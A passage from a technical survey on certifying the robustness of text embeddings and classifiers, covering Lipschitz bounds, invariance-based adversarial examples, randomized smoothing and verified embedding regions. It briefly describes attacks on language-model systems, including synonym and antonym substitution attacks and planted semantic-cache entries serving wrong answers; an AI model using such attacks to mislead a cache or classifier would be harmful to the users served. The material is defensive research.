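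*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) instead adds a penalty during training to encourage both bounds. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi object to this type of method because the trained network may still violate the bounds. Their network is the gradient of a suitable convex function plus a multiple of the input, so choosing two numbers, α and β, fixes the lower bound at α and the upper bound at α + β. They applied it to estimating uncertainty and learning monotone functions, not to text.

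Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz encoder would not be enough, because both bounds depend on the distance between inputs. Suppose we measure that distance in word edits. The nurse's rewording is five edits away, so it must move the embedding by at least 5L₁. The overdose is one edit away, so it can move the embedding by at most L₂. A positive gap requires the overdose to move the embedding farther than the rewording does, so L₂ must be more than 5L₁. An encoder with a distortion of 5 or less would therefore fail on this instruction. The instruction needs an upper bound on how far rewordings move the embedding and a lower bound on how far changes of meaning move it, which are the two numbers in the selective gap.

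### The trade-off in image classifiers

Much of the work on image classifiers pursued only the upper bound, trying to stop small disturbances from changing a model's answer. This left room for the opposite failure, in which an edit changes what a picture shows but the model's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues studied such edits and called them invariance-based adversarial examples.

Their first demonstration used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier had to identify which sphere a point was on without access to ten of the coordinates. It scored nearly 100% on ordinary test points. However, moving a point along the outer sphere could change the classifier's answer, which is excessive sensitivity. Moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one through the ten hidden coordinates could leave the answer unchanged, which is excessive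 invariance. Each kind of attack worked on only one of the spheres, so testing only one kind would have missed the failures on the other sphere.

They then used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm searched slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits for the closest match. It then copied over only the pixels needed to make the original look like the other digit, typically about 25 of the 784. Forty people labelled the results. According to the paper's text, at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new digit for 48 of the 100 images, but a table gives 55%. Tramèr and colleagues later reported 55 images under the 70% rule, along with 34 unchanged and 18 undecided. Those figures add up to 107, whereas 48 would bring the total to 100, so 48 is the more plausible count.

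The 2019 results are weak evidence of a trade-off. On images that people saw as a different digit after the change, an undefended model's answer matched the new label 54% of the time. Five models built to resist disturbances scored between 27% and 58%, and two of them beat the undefended model, with 56% and 58%. In the 2020 paper, the undefended model scored 80% on this test, well above all five. In a better controlled comparison, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models against increasingly large disturbances. Models trained against larger disturbances changed their answer less often when the digit changed.

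They also tested a certified model, whose developers had proved that for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make its answer wrong. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images within this limit. The model still gave the original label for 96% of them, as expected from the proof, but its label matched the human viewers' on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that every image within the limit still showed the same digit, which was often not the case for human viewers.

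The conflict comes from using a ball as the certified set. If the distance is misaligned, some image of the same digit lies farther from the original than the nearest image of a different digit. A small ball leaves out the same-digit image, and a ball large enough to include it also includes the different-digit image. Using two finite lists, one of rewordings and one of changes of meaning, avoids this conflict because it is geometrically possible for an encoder to place every listed rewording close to the original and every listed change of meaning far away.

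The image results also concern a model's final answers. Tramèr and colleagues state that their argument implies nothing about internal features, and they cite work in which robust models had features that were harder to confuse. An embedding is closer to an internal feature than to a final answer, so the trade-off applies to a similarity decision with a fixed threshold but not necessarily to the vectors being compared.

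Later experiments suggest that training on both kinds of example reduces the conflict. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, reproduced the trade-off on MNIST. Training against disturbances raised accuracy on disturbed images from 0% to 88.9% but lowered accuracy on hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. A model trained on both kinds of image scored 79.0% on disturbed images and 71.0% on hand-altered digits. Ten people had to relabel the altered training images because the earlier algorithm's labels were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary model on the algorithm's labels reduced its accuracy on normal digits to 7.9%.

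Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested BERT on deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One attack replaced words with synonyms to make the model change a correct answer. The other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the model kept its old answer. They compared ordinary training with SAFER, a certified method that trains on random synonym replacements, and with their own method, which pulls synonym versions closer in the model's internal space and pushes antonym versions away.

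| Training method | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model more stable under synonym substitution but less sensitive to antonyms. The balanced method improved on ordinary training in both respects, so the trade-off is not inevitable, but its gain against synonyms was less than half as large as SAFER's. The rates are approximate because the word lists are imperfect. For example, replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes the meaning, and some antonyms don't change the correct answer.

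### Lost information and poor comparison

If no threshold separates the two lists, a more complicated rule might still do so, such as a classifier trained on pairs of embeddings. *Similarity Is Not Validity* gives a limit that applies to every such rule. Let X be the stored question, the new question and the stored answer. Let Z be the embeddings of the two questions, and let Y record whether the stored answer is right for the new question. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Since the encoder computes Z from X,

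I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

The last term is the information about Y that the text contains beyond what the embeddings contain. If it is positive, the embeddings have lost information about the right decision, and no matching rule can recover it. In the simplest case, two questions that need different answers have identical embeddings, so any rule that uses only embeddings must treat them alike.

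The equation holds for every encoder, but it does not determine whether the last term is positive for a particular one. A high similarity between a sentence and its negation is not enough evidence that it is. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" moved the embedding by 0.31, in a fairly consistent direction across different objects. Ranking images by that direction alone was correct about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concludes that the vectors contain the negation but the comparison does not use it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis and gives more weight to the entries of the vector that respond most to negation.

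Attempts to reconstruct texts from their embeddings also suggest that much of the wording survives. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained one model to guess a text from its vector and another to correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the target. From a commercial OpenAI encoder, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. They cite an earlier attack that recovered 92% of texts 32 tokens long. Predictable phrasing may have contributed to some successes, and the study did not separately measure how often numbers survived. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the embedding lost the information, since a better attack might succeed.

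Theory also gives a reason to doubt that information disappears completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under standard assumptions about training, a decoder-only transformer (the design behind most chatbots) gives different texts different vectors at the last token, with probability 1. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same vector. The theorem does not cover encoders that average their token vectors, and rounding can still make two vectors identical. It also sets no minimum distance between vectors, so an encoder can give every text a different vector and still have a negative selective gap.

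*Similarity Is Not Validity* tests whether embeddings lose information, using cache entries that an attacker has planted to serve wrong answers. A simple classifier blocked 61.5% of these entries when it used the embeddings of the new and stored questions, and 76.3% when it also used the embedding of the stored answer. A language model had generated each answer from the stored question without randomness, so the answer could not contain information that the question's text lacked. The paper concludes that the question's embedding must have lost the information behind the improvement, and it proposes a defence that uses the question's text.

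This conclusion is too strong. The answer comes from a large language model, and a simple classifier could not reproduce the model's computation even if it had the whole question. The answer's embedding may have helped by making information already in the question's embedding easier to use. The experiment shows that this classifier could not extract that information from the question's embedding. This is a practical problem for a cache, but it does not prove that the last term of the equation is positive.

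The clearest proof that an embedding has lost a distinction would be two texts with different meanings and identical stored vectors. Vectors that differ by less than the variation between repeated runs of the encoder would be nearly as strong evidence. If R_sig is well above that variation, the embedding has kept the distinctions on the list, even if the gap is negative. In the plane example, the meaning-changing edit at 5° lies between the rewordings at 4° and 7°, so no cosine threshold can accept both rewordings and reject the edit. Another kind of rule could, because the three vectors are different, but fitting a rule to three points gives no reason to expect it to be right about the next sentence.

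## Bounds computed from the encoder itself

A drift radius covers only the texts on its list. A bound calculated from the encoder's weights could cover every text within, say, two edits of the original without running the encoder on any of them. It would supply the missing Lipschitz constant for the step from text to embedding.

### Word counts and early document vectors

*On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) proves such bounds for three older ways of turning text into a vector. It uses the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words.

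The simplest method concatenates the word vectors. Replacing s words then moves the result by at most √s times the largest distance between any two word vectors. This bound doesn't depend on the document's length, because each word has its own block of entries and the blocks for unreplaced words stay the same.

TF-IDF, the classic method of search engines, ignores word order. Each word in the dictionary gets one entry, which is its share of the words in the document multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. For a document of T words, Catellier and colleagues prove that replacing s of them moves the vector by at most

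4 · m · v · s / T

where m is the number of times the most frequent word occurs and v is the largest weight. If m stays the same, a document ten times as long has a bound ten times as small.

Scaling the vector to length 1 changes the dependence from s/T to √(s/T). The dose instruction shows why. It has seven different words, and if they all have equal weight, changing "20" to "200" leaves six of the seven in common. The cosine is 6/7, or 0.857, and the distance is √(2/7) = 0.53. In a prescription of 700 different words, the same edit moves the vector by √(2/700) = 0.053. The text is a hundred times as long and the movement is a tenth as large. In an experiment with film reviews, Catellier and colleagues replaced five random words in documents of increasing length and saw the distance fall at about the predicted rate. (The condition on s in their printed theorem excludes even a single replacement,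 so it has probably lost a factor of T.)

They call it satisfying that small changes matter little in long documents. This has benefits for a drift check, but it also makes the overdose harder to detect as the prescription gets longer.

Their third method, doc2vec, solves a small optimization problem for each new document to find the vector that best helps predict each word from its neighbours. They proved that doc2vec has a Lipschitz constant too. But the Hamming distance can't compare texts of different lengths, so none of these bounds covers an inserted or deleted word.

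### From character edits to a certified radius

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives a bound that does cover insertions and deletions. It applies to convolutional text classifiers, which are simpler than sentence encoders. The classifier gives each character a vector and slides a filter along the text, combining several neighbouring vectors at a time. It then sums the filter's outputs over all positions and computes a score for each class from the total.

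The Levenshtein distance compares strings of characters, but after the first layer the text is a sequence of vectors. The method therefore uses the ERP distance, which compares sequences of vectors. It is the smallest total over all ways of editing one sequence into the other, where inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing a vector with another adds the distance between them. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and we measure vectors by their largest entry, every edit adds 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

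Each layer then gets its own Lipschitz constant:

- For the character vectors, the constant M(E) is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. One edit can't cost more than this.
- A filter that covers q characters has q weight matrices, one for each place in its window. Every character passes through all q places as the filter slides along, so the constant M(K) is the sum of the q matrix norms.
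- Setting negative numbers to zero, which the network does after each filter, never increases a distance. Adding up the positions doesn't either, by the triangle inequality.
- The gap between the scores of classes y and ŷ changes by at most ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ times the change in the total, where w_y and w_ŷ are the two classes' weight vectors.

Multiplying the constants gives the most that a single edit can change the gap:

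G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K⁽¹⁾) · … · M(K⁽ˡ⁾) · M(E)

If the winning class leads by 2.6 and G is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6, but three edits could reverse the order. The certified radius is therefore 2. In general, the radius is the lead divided by G and rounded down, for whichever rival gives the smallest result.

Ordinary training makes this product too large. On film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, an ordinarily trained classifier was 87.2% accurate, but G was 129 and the method certified none of the sentences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant during training, which kept G at 1. Accuracy fell to 66.6%, but the method could then certify 7.2% of the sentences.

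The results were better on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. Accuracy without edits was 74.80%. The table gives the share of articles the classifier still sorts correctly after the worst possible edits, according to three methods of checking.

| Method | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the Lipschitz bound | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Exhaustive check of every edited text | 62.07% | too slow |
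| Left standing by a strong attack | 62.20% | 46.47% |

The exhaustive check showed that for about 23% of the articles, no single edit could make the classifier wrong, but the bound could not prove it. With two edits, the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%. The bound is much faster, taking a hundredth of a second, compared with an average of 29 seconds to check every text one edit away from an article. There can be up to 85,686 such texts. An older method, which tracks a range for every number inside the network, certified only 29.10% and was slower than the exhaustive check.

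Changing a digit usually doesn't change the topic of a news article, so a radius of one or two characters is harmless for news topics. For the dose instruction, the same radius would include the overdose.

### Pooling and scaling to unit length

We could turn this classifier into an encoder by removing the last layer and scaling the total to length 1. This scaling has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, two vectors of length 0.001 that point in opposite directions are 0.002 apart before scaling and 2 apart afterwards. If every vector has length at least r, the constant is 1/r.

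Scaling also cancels the benefit of dividing each layer by its constant. If we make the weights a hundred times smaller, the total moves a hundred times less, but it is also a hundred times shorter, so its direction changes as much as before. What matters is how far an edit moves the total relative to its length. Let M be the product of the layer constants up to the total, and let ρ be the total's length. Then k edits can turn the embedding by an angle of at most arcsin(kM/ρ), provided kM is less than ρ. By the angular bound, a pair at angle α stays accepted if

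α + arcsin(kM/ρ) ≤ arccos θ

A pair with the weather query's similarity of 0.94 and threshold of 0.90 has a margin of 5.9°, whose sine is 0.103. For the bound to certify one edit, the total's length ρ must therefore be at least 9.7M. An empty text has a total of zero, and each added character changes the total by at most M. "Weather India" has 13 characters, so ρ is at most 13M, and k is at most 13 × 0.103 = 1.3. Even a perfectly trained network of this kind could certify at most one edit to this text, and only if the characters' contributions pointed in nearly the same direction.

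Most sentence encoders average their token vectors instead of adding them. This makes no difference after scaling, because dividing by the number of tokens leaves the direction unchanged. Before scaling, the average of n token vectors moves by at most 1/√n times their combined movement (the square root of the sum of their squared movements). Some encoders instead keep only the last token's vector. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) gives this step a constant of 1, so there is no 1/√n reduction.

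### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

A convolutional network combines neighbouring vectors with weights that are fixed after training, whereas the weights in attention depend on the text. Each token's new vector is a weighted average over all tokens. Attention computes the weights by taking dot products between the token vectors and applying softmax, which turns the dot products into positive numbers that add up to 1.

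A case with three tokens, each a single number, shows what goes wrong. Let the tokens be 0, R and −R, and set all the trained matrices to 1. The first token's dot products with the three tokens are all zero, so its weights are equal and its output is 0. Now increase the first token from 0 to a tiny number ε. Its dot product with R becomes slightly positive and its dot product with −R slightly negative, so the average shifts toward R. The output becomes approximately

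ε · (2R² + 1) / 3

The layer multiplies the movement by 67 if R is 10, and by 6,667 if R is 100. No constant bounds this factor for every R.

Layer normalization, which most transformers already use, keeps token vectors within a known range by rescaling each one so that its entries have a standard spread. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on that range. But layer normalization divides by the spread of the entries, which can be almost zero, so it has the same weakness as scaling to unit length. Software usually adds a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If this number is 0.00001, the layer can still magnify a movement about 316 times.

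### What local bounds for attention depend on

Earlier local bounds used the sizes of the weight matrices, the sizes of the token vectors and the number of tokens. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, added the attention weights themselves. At a given input, they prove that one attention head magnifies a small movement by at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · max ‖M(Pᵢ)‖)

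X holds the token vectors, and P is the table of attention weights, with one row Pᵢ for each token. The matrix A produces the dot products, and W_V transforms the vectors before the head averages them. The new term, M(Pᵢ), measures how much a token's attention weights shift when its dot products change.

The size of M(Pᵢ) is at most 1/2, which it reaches when a token divides its attention equally between two others. It is only 0.02 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, because a small change in the dot products then hardly affects the weights. It is also small when a token spreads its attention evenly over many others. This bound can use the attention pattern the model actually produced, whereas earlier bounds had to assume a bad case for every token.

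One earlier bound grows with N², where N is the number of tokens, and another with √N. Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can grow in proportion to N, so the √N bound could be tighter on long enough inputs. But theirs was the tightest when they tested a large image transformer on 5,000 pictures, each divided into 196 patches. They also tightened the √N bound by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 for long inputs, depending on the weights.

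These figures describe the slope at a single input. Replacing a word makes the token vector jump, so bounding the effect requires the steepest slope anywhere between the old vector and the new one. A token with all its attention in one place before and after the replacement may split it evenly at some point between the two vectors, where M(Pᵢ) is largest.

The bound also covers only one layer. Suppose an encoder has 12 attention layers and a text has 256 tokens. If each layer contributes a factor of √256 = 16 and everything else contributes a factor of 1, the product is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Averaging the tokens divides this by 16, which still leaves about 2 × 10¹³. Two points on the unit sphere are never more than 2 apart, so any bound above 2 on the embedding's movement gives no information.

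### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz limit

Constraining the product from the start of training might keep it small, as it did for the convolutional classifiers. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed layer normalization, scaled down the dot products in attention and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

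Newhouse and colleagues also had to change how layers connect. A transformer layer normally adds its output to its input. Even if the layer's own Lipschitz constant is 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so 12 such steps could multiply distances by 4,096. They replaced the sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1 as long as the vectors stay within a fixed size.

They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

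| Model | Proved Lipschitz bound | Correct next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Strict limits | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Loosest limits, four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model's actual sensitivity is probably far below 10²⁶⁴. Its largest activation on a large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate can use only a proven bound, and dividing any realistic margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius of practically zero.

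Even a bound of 10 would be hard to use for text. Newhouse and colleagues measure input changes by the largest change at any one token position, so replacing fifty words can count as no more than replacing one. In their units, a token vector has a size of at most 1, and replacing a token can move its vector by up to 2, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 20.

Strict limits worked better in a small model. With about two million parameters and trained on Shakespeare, it reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. A sentence encoder might lose less accuracy under the same limits, since comparing sentences is a different task from predicting the next token, but the experiment does not test this.

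### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a less sensitive model from an existing one, so we don't have to calculate how sensitive the original is. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes a vote. Two nearby inputs have mostly the same noisy copies, so their votes can't differ much. This argument doesn't depend on what is inside the model, so it also works for transformers.

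If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, where p is more than half, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 90% gives a radius of 1.28σ, and 99% gives 2.33σ.

Nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy, so the software estimates the true share p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If 1,000 copies all vote the same way, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to 3.81σ. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 copies each took more than 1,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original model, so a service has to use the vote for its real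 decisions.

Words need different kinds of noise. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, designed one for each of four ways to alter a text:

| Change to the text | Random noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | How far down the synonym lists the replacements are |
| Reordering | Shuffling words within groups | Total number of places the words move |
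| Inserting words | Shuffling, plus Gaussian noise on the word vectors | Places moved, and distance between word vectors |
| Deleting words | Shuffling, plus blanking words at random | Places moved, and number of words deleted |

For reordering, the radius is the group size multiplied by the difference between the top two classes' vote shares. With groups of ten words and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 8 places. Swapping two neighbouring words counts as 2 places, so the certificate covers four such swaps. It also covers swapping "nurse" and "doctor" in "the nurse called the doctor", which counts as 6 places and reverses who called whom.

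Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over three datasets and two models, one of them the transformer BERT. The models classified texts by topic or sentiment. The average combines several kinds of attack, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for one- and two-character edits.

A similarity decision about a fixed document is also a classifier, with the two classes "accept" and "reject", so an operator could smooth it in the same way. Suppose the software hides each word of a query with probability 0.9, embeds many such copies and accepts the document if most of them reach the threshold. If someone then replaces d words, the noise hides all of them in 0.9ᵈ of the copies, and those copies are the same as they would have been before the replacement. The share of copies that vote for acceptance can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵈ. For three replaced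 words, this is 27 percentage points, so an original share of 78% is enough for a certificate. Six replaced words require 97%, and seven cannot be certified even if every copy votes for acceptance.

This could work for a long article that repeats its topic in every paragraph. For the dose instruction, 48% of the copies would have every word hidden, and few of the rest would leave both "not" and "20" visible.

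*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a more refined calculation to find the largest number of changed tokens for which the probability of an unsafe result stays below a chosen limit. It combines this number with a radius for a second input, such as an image. Certifying much larger numbers of changed tokens remains difficult, according to the paper.

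### Smoothed embeddings

Averaging the embeddings of the noisy copies, instead of counting votes, gives a guarantee for the vector itself. Pautov and colleagues get their constant of about 0.80/σ for image encoders this way. If such an encoder's output can move by 0.595 before another prototype becomes the nearest, the input can change by 0.595σ/0.80, or about 0.75σ.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove a bound directly on the cosine. First they calculate the average cosine c between the embeddings of the noisy copies and the embedding of the original, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1, S = (1 + c)/2. If the input changes by at most ε, the cosine between its new averaged embedding and the original embedding is at least

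2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. For an average cosine of 0.96, S is 0.98. A change of half a standard deviation then leaves a cosine of at least 0.88, and a change of a full standard deviation leaves at least 0.71. This is a drift radius for every input in a ball, including inputs that nobody has listed. Like the drift radius of a declared family, it serves a whole collection of documents.

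Xia and colleagues tested the method on image encoders, including CLIP. They also trained a component to remove noise from images before encoding, because ordinary encoders handle noisy inputs badly.

LipSim, an image-similarity measure that Ghazanfari and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides a deterministic guarantee without sampling. Its encoder consists of layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a margin between two similarity scores translates into a distance between images. It is the closest image counterpart to a certified similarity decision for text, but it relies on pixel distances and a specially built network.

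Adding Gaussian noise to word vectors would extend the method of Xia and colleagues to text. To cover the replacement of one word with another, ε would have to be at least the distance between their vectors. If σ equals this distance, even a classifier choosing between only these two words would pick the wrong one from the noisy vector 31% of the time. The guarantee holds because the noise makes the words hard to tell apart, whether they are synonyms or "20" and "200".

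### Transformer sentence encoders in 2026

No published certificate appears to give an ordinary transformer sentence encoder a useful radius in words or characters. Brau and colleagues write in their tutorial that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz limits in transformers more useful for stable training than for certificates. The Lipschitz method that Luo and colleagues present for certified language models in their July 2026 review is the convolutional one that uses the Levenshtein distance.

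Several papers from 2026 partly address this problem. *WARP* (2026) corrects mistakes in transformer text classifiers and calculates a certified radius for each corrected example. The radius depends on the norms of only two weight matrices near the end of the network, so it is not uselessly small. But it applies to the vector that enters those last layers, and the method does not bound how far an edit to the text moves that vector. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* covers every step from word vectors to embedding and argues that each has a finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are bounded, but it does not show that the overall constant is small.

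Tokenization is another obstacle. The bound for convolutional classifiers starts from single characters, but modern encoders first group characters into tokens, and a typo can change the grouping. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution", which may be one token or four ("re", "v", "ol" and "ution"). Splitting words in unusual ways, without changing any characters, lowered the accuracy of a model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%. A bound on character edits would have to include the most that one edit can change the tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to extending their method to transformers, and know of no Lipschitz constant for a tokenizer.

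Koomullil's certificate requires none of these constants, but it covers only the declared texts. To cover unlisted texts, an operator can either smooth the decision, which takes many runs, or replace the encoder with a simpler network, which lowers accuracy.

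## Verified regions of embedding space and the sentences they contain

Certifying an encoder is hard because bounds on the step from text to vector are either too large to use or take many noisy runs to estimate. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, leave this step out of the proof. They run the encoder on a sentence and its rewordings, draw a region of embedding space around the resulting points, and prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that region. Any sentence whose embedding falls inside the region gets that answer, even if it was not one of the rewordings.

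The main example is a chatbot that has to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. Users can phrase this question in many ways, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", so a classifier uses the embedding of each message to detect it. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 messages for this task, and in half of them the user is asking the question or might be asking it. A second dataset has 2,917 messages, 1,417 of which are medical queries that a chatbot should perhaps decline to answer.

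### Balls, boxes and rotated boxes

The simplest region is a ball, which contains every vector within a distance ε of a sentence's embedding. If we measure distance by the largest change in any one entry, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. Its shape doesn't depend on how rewordings move the embedding. Casadio and colleagues therefore also build boxes, or hyper-rectangles, from the rewordings. In each dimension, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among the sentence and its rewordings. They call such a region a semantic subspace.

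In the plane example, the query at 0° and its rewordings at 4° and 7° have the coordinates (1, 0), (0.998, 0.070) and (0.993, 0.122), so the box is 0.007 wide and 0.122 high. A meaning-changing edit at −5° would lie within the drift radius but outside the box, because both rewordings are at positive angles. The edit at 5° is inside the box because it lies between the two rewordings.

Casadio and colleagues apply boxes to classifiers, but a box can also certify a similarity decision. To find the lowest similarity between a document and any point in the box, we multiply the document's coordinate in each dimension by whichever end of the box gives the smaller product, then add the products. For the document at −33°, this gives 0.766, the same as the angular bound. Adding the rewording at −9° lowered the angular bound to 0.743, below the threshold of 0.75. The box still guarantees a similarity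 of at least 0.762, because its bound depends on the direction of the drift as well as its size. The box isn't always the better choice, since in hundreds of dimensions its corners can be much farther out than any rewording.

The convex hull would be a tighter region. It is the smallest region that contains the listed points and every straight line between any two of its own points. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The hull is also too tight for unit-length embeddings, which lie on a sphere. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the interior, so the hull touches the sphere only at the listed points and contains no other embedding. The region must therefore be looser than the hull to cover unlisted sentences.

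An axis-aligned box can also be too loose. If the points lie along a diagonal, most of the box is empty. Casadio and colleagues therefore rotate the data first to align the directions in which the points vary most with the axes. For large boxes around many sentences, they also move the sides inward to exclude known sentences of the other class, each time choosing the side that loses the fewest wanted sentences.

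### Training and proof

The classifier is small enough to make a proof feasible. It takes 30 numbers per sentence and has about 4,000 parameters, while the smallest encoder in the study has 22 million. But an ordinarily trained classifier often changes its answer within a box, so Casadio and colleagues also train classifiers on the boxes. During training, an algorithm searches each box for a point that the classifier gets badly wrong. It moves a point in the direction that increases the error, returns it to the box if it leaves, and then trains the classifier on the resulting point.

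A separate program, the verifier, then attempts the proof. One type calculates upper and lower limits for each number in the network, layer by layer. These limits can be loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and the network computes x − x, the answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges gets limits of −1 and 1. The verifier ERAN tracks some relations between numbers but still loses precision. Marabou instead splits the problem into cases in which the network is linear and solves each one. With enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

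The share of boxes that can be verified depends heavily on the verifier. For the same classifier and medical boxes, αβ-CROWN, which combines bounds with case-splitting, verified 88.41%, Marabou 82.24%, ERAN 57.36% and CORA 29.10%. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the classifier changes its answer inside the box.

### Verifiability and generalisability

Casadio and colleagues define verifiability as the share of regions that the verifier can prove. A high value is easy to get with tiny regions, but these may contain no sentences beyond the ones used to build them. They therefore introduce generalisability, the share of newly generated rewordings whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. They generated 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries, mostly by adding typos or repeating, deleting and reordering words.

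| Regions | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, training on the regions | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 98.22% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions: boxes around word-level changes | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries: cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 99.60% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries: cubes, ε = 0.05 | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
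| Medical queries: boxes around rewritten sentences | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

ERAN produced the figures for the smallest cubes, and Marabou produced the other proofs. For the medical queries, almost all of the smallest cubes can be verified, but they contain only 10 of the 11,209 variants. A single box around all the robot questions, shrunk to exclude the other class, contains 50.91% of the variants, but ERAN could not verify it.

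Boxes built from rewordings improve this trade-off. On the robot questions, their average volume is 28% larger than that of the cubes with ε = 0.05, but in 30 dimensions this makes their sides less than 1% longer. The boxes contain more of the variants, and Marabou verifies far more of the boxes than of the cubes, so shape matters as well as size. On the medical queries, the boxes have 200 times the volume of the cubes but contain almost the same share of variants, so they improve only verifiability.

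Adding rewordings to the training data without searching the boxes for bad points was less effective, and it lowered verifiability for the medical boxes in the table from 61.57% to 38.22%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reduces verifiability, but their Marabou results for the robot questions are mixed. Training with added typos raised verifiability for the word-level boxes from 11.69% to 13.90%.

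Neither measure gives the share of new variants that are certain to get the right answer. The last column of the table counts variants inside any box, including boxes that the verifier failed to prove. If the proved boxes held a proportional share of the variants, the guarantee would cover about 22% of the variants of robot questions and 24% of those of medical queries. The real shares may well be lower, because smaller boxes are easier to prove and contain fewer variants. The test is also easy, because the variants come from the same sentences as the boxes and mostly from the same kinds of automatic change. The result is therefore little evidence of how many questions the boxes would contain if users phrased them in a completely new way.

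### The embedding gap and embedding errors

The proof covers vectors, but the chatbot's designer cares about sentences, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Most points in a region don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can run the encoder backwards to list the sentences that do fall inside. Some of those sentences may not have the meaning the region is meant to capture.

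One example from the robot questions is the message "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of the rephrasings generated by Vicuna, a language model, was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human.

The false rephrasing could end up in the verified region in two ways. If nobody notices the mistake, the software uses the sentence to build the box, so the box contains it. Even if someone deletes it from the list, the encoder might still place it among the correct rewordings. In either case, the verifier can correctly prove that the classifier answers "yes, this asks whether I am human" throughout the box, even though that answer is wrong for this sentence. Better verification can't fix this, because the verifier doesn't check what the sentence means.

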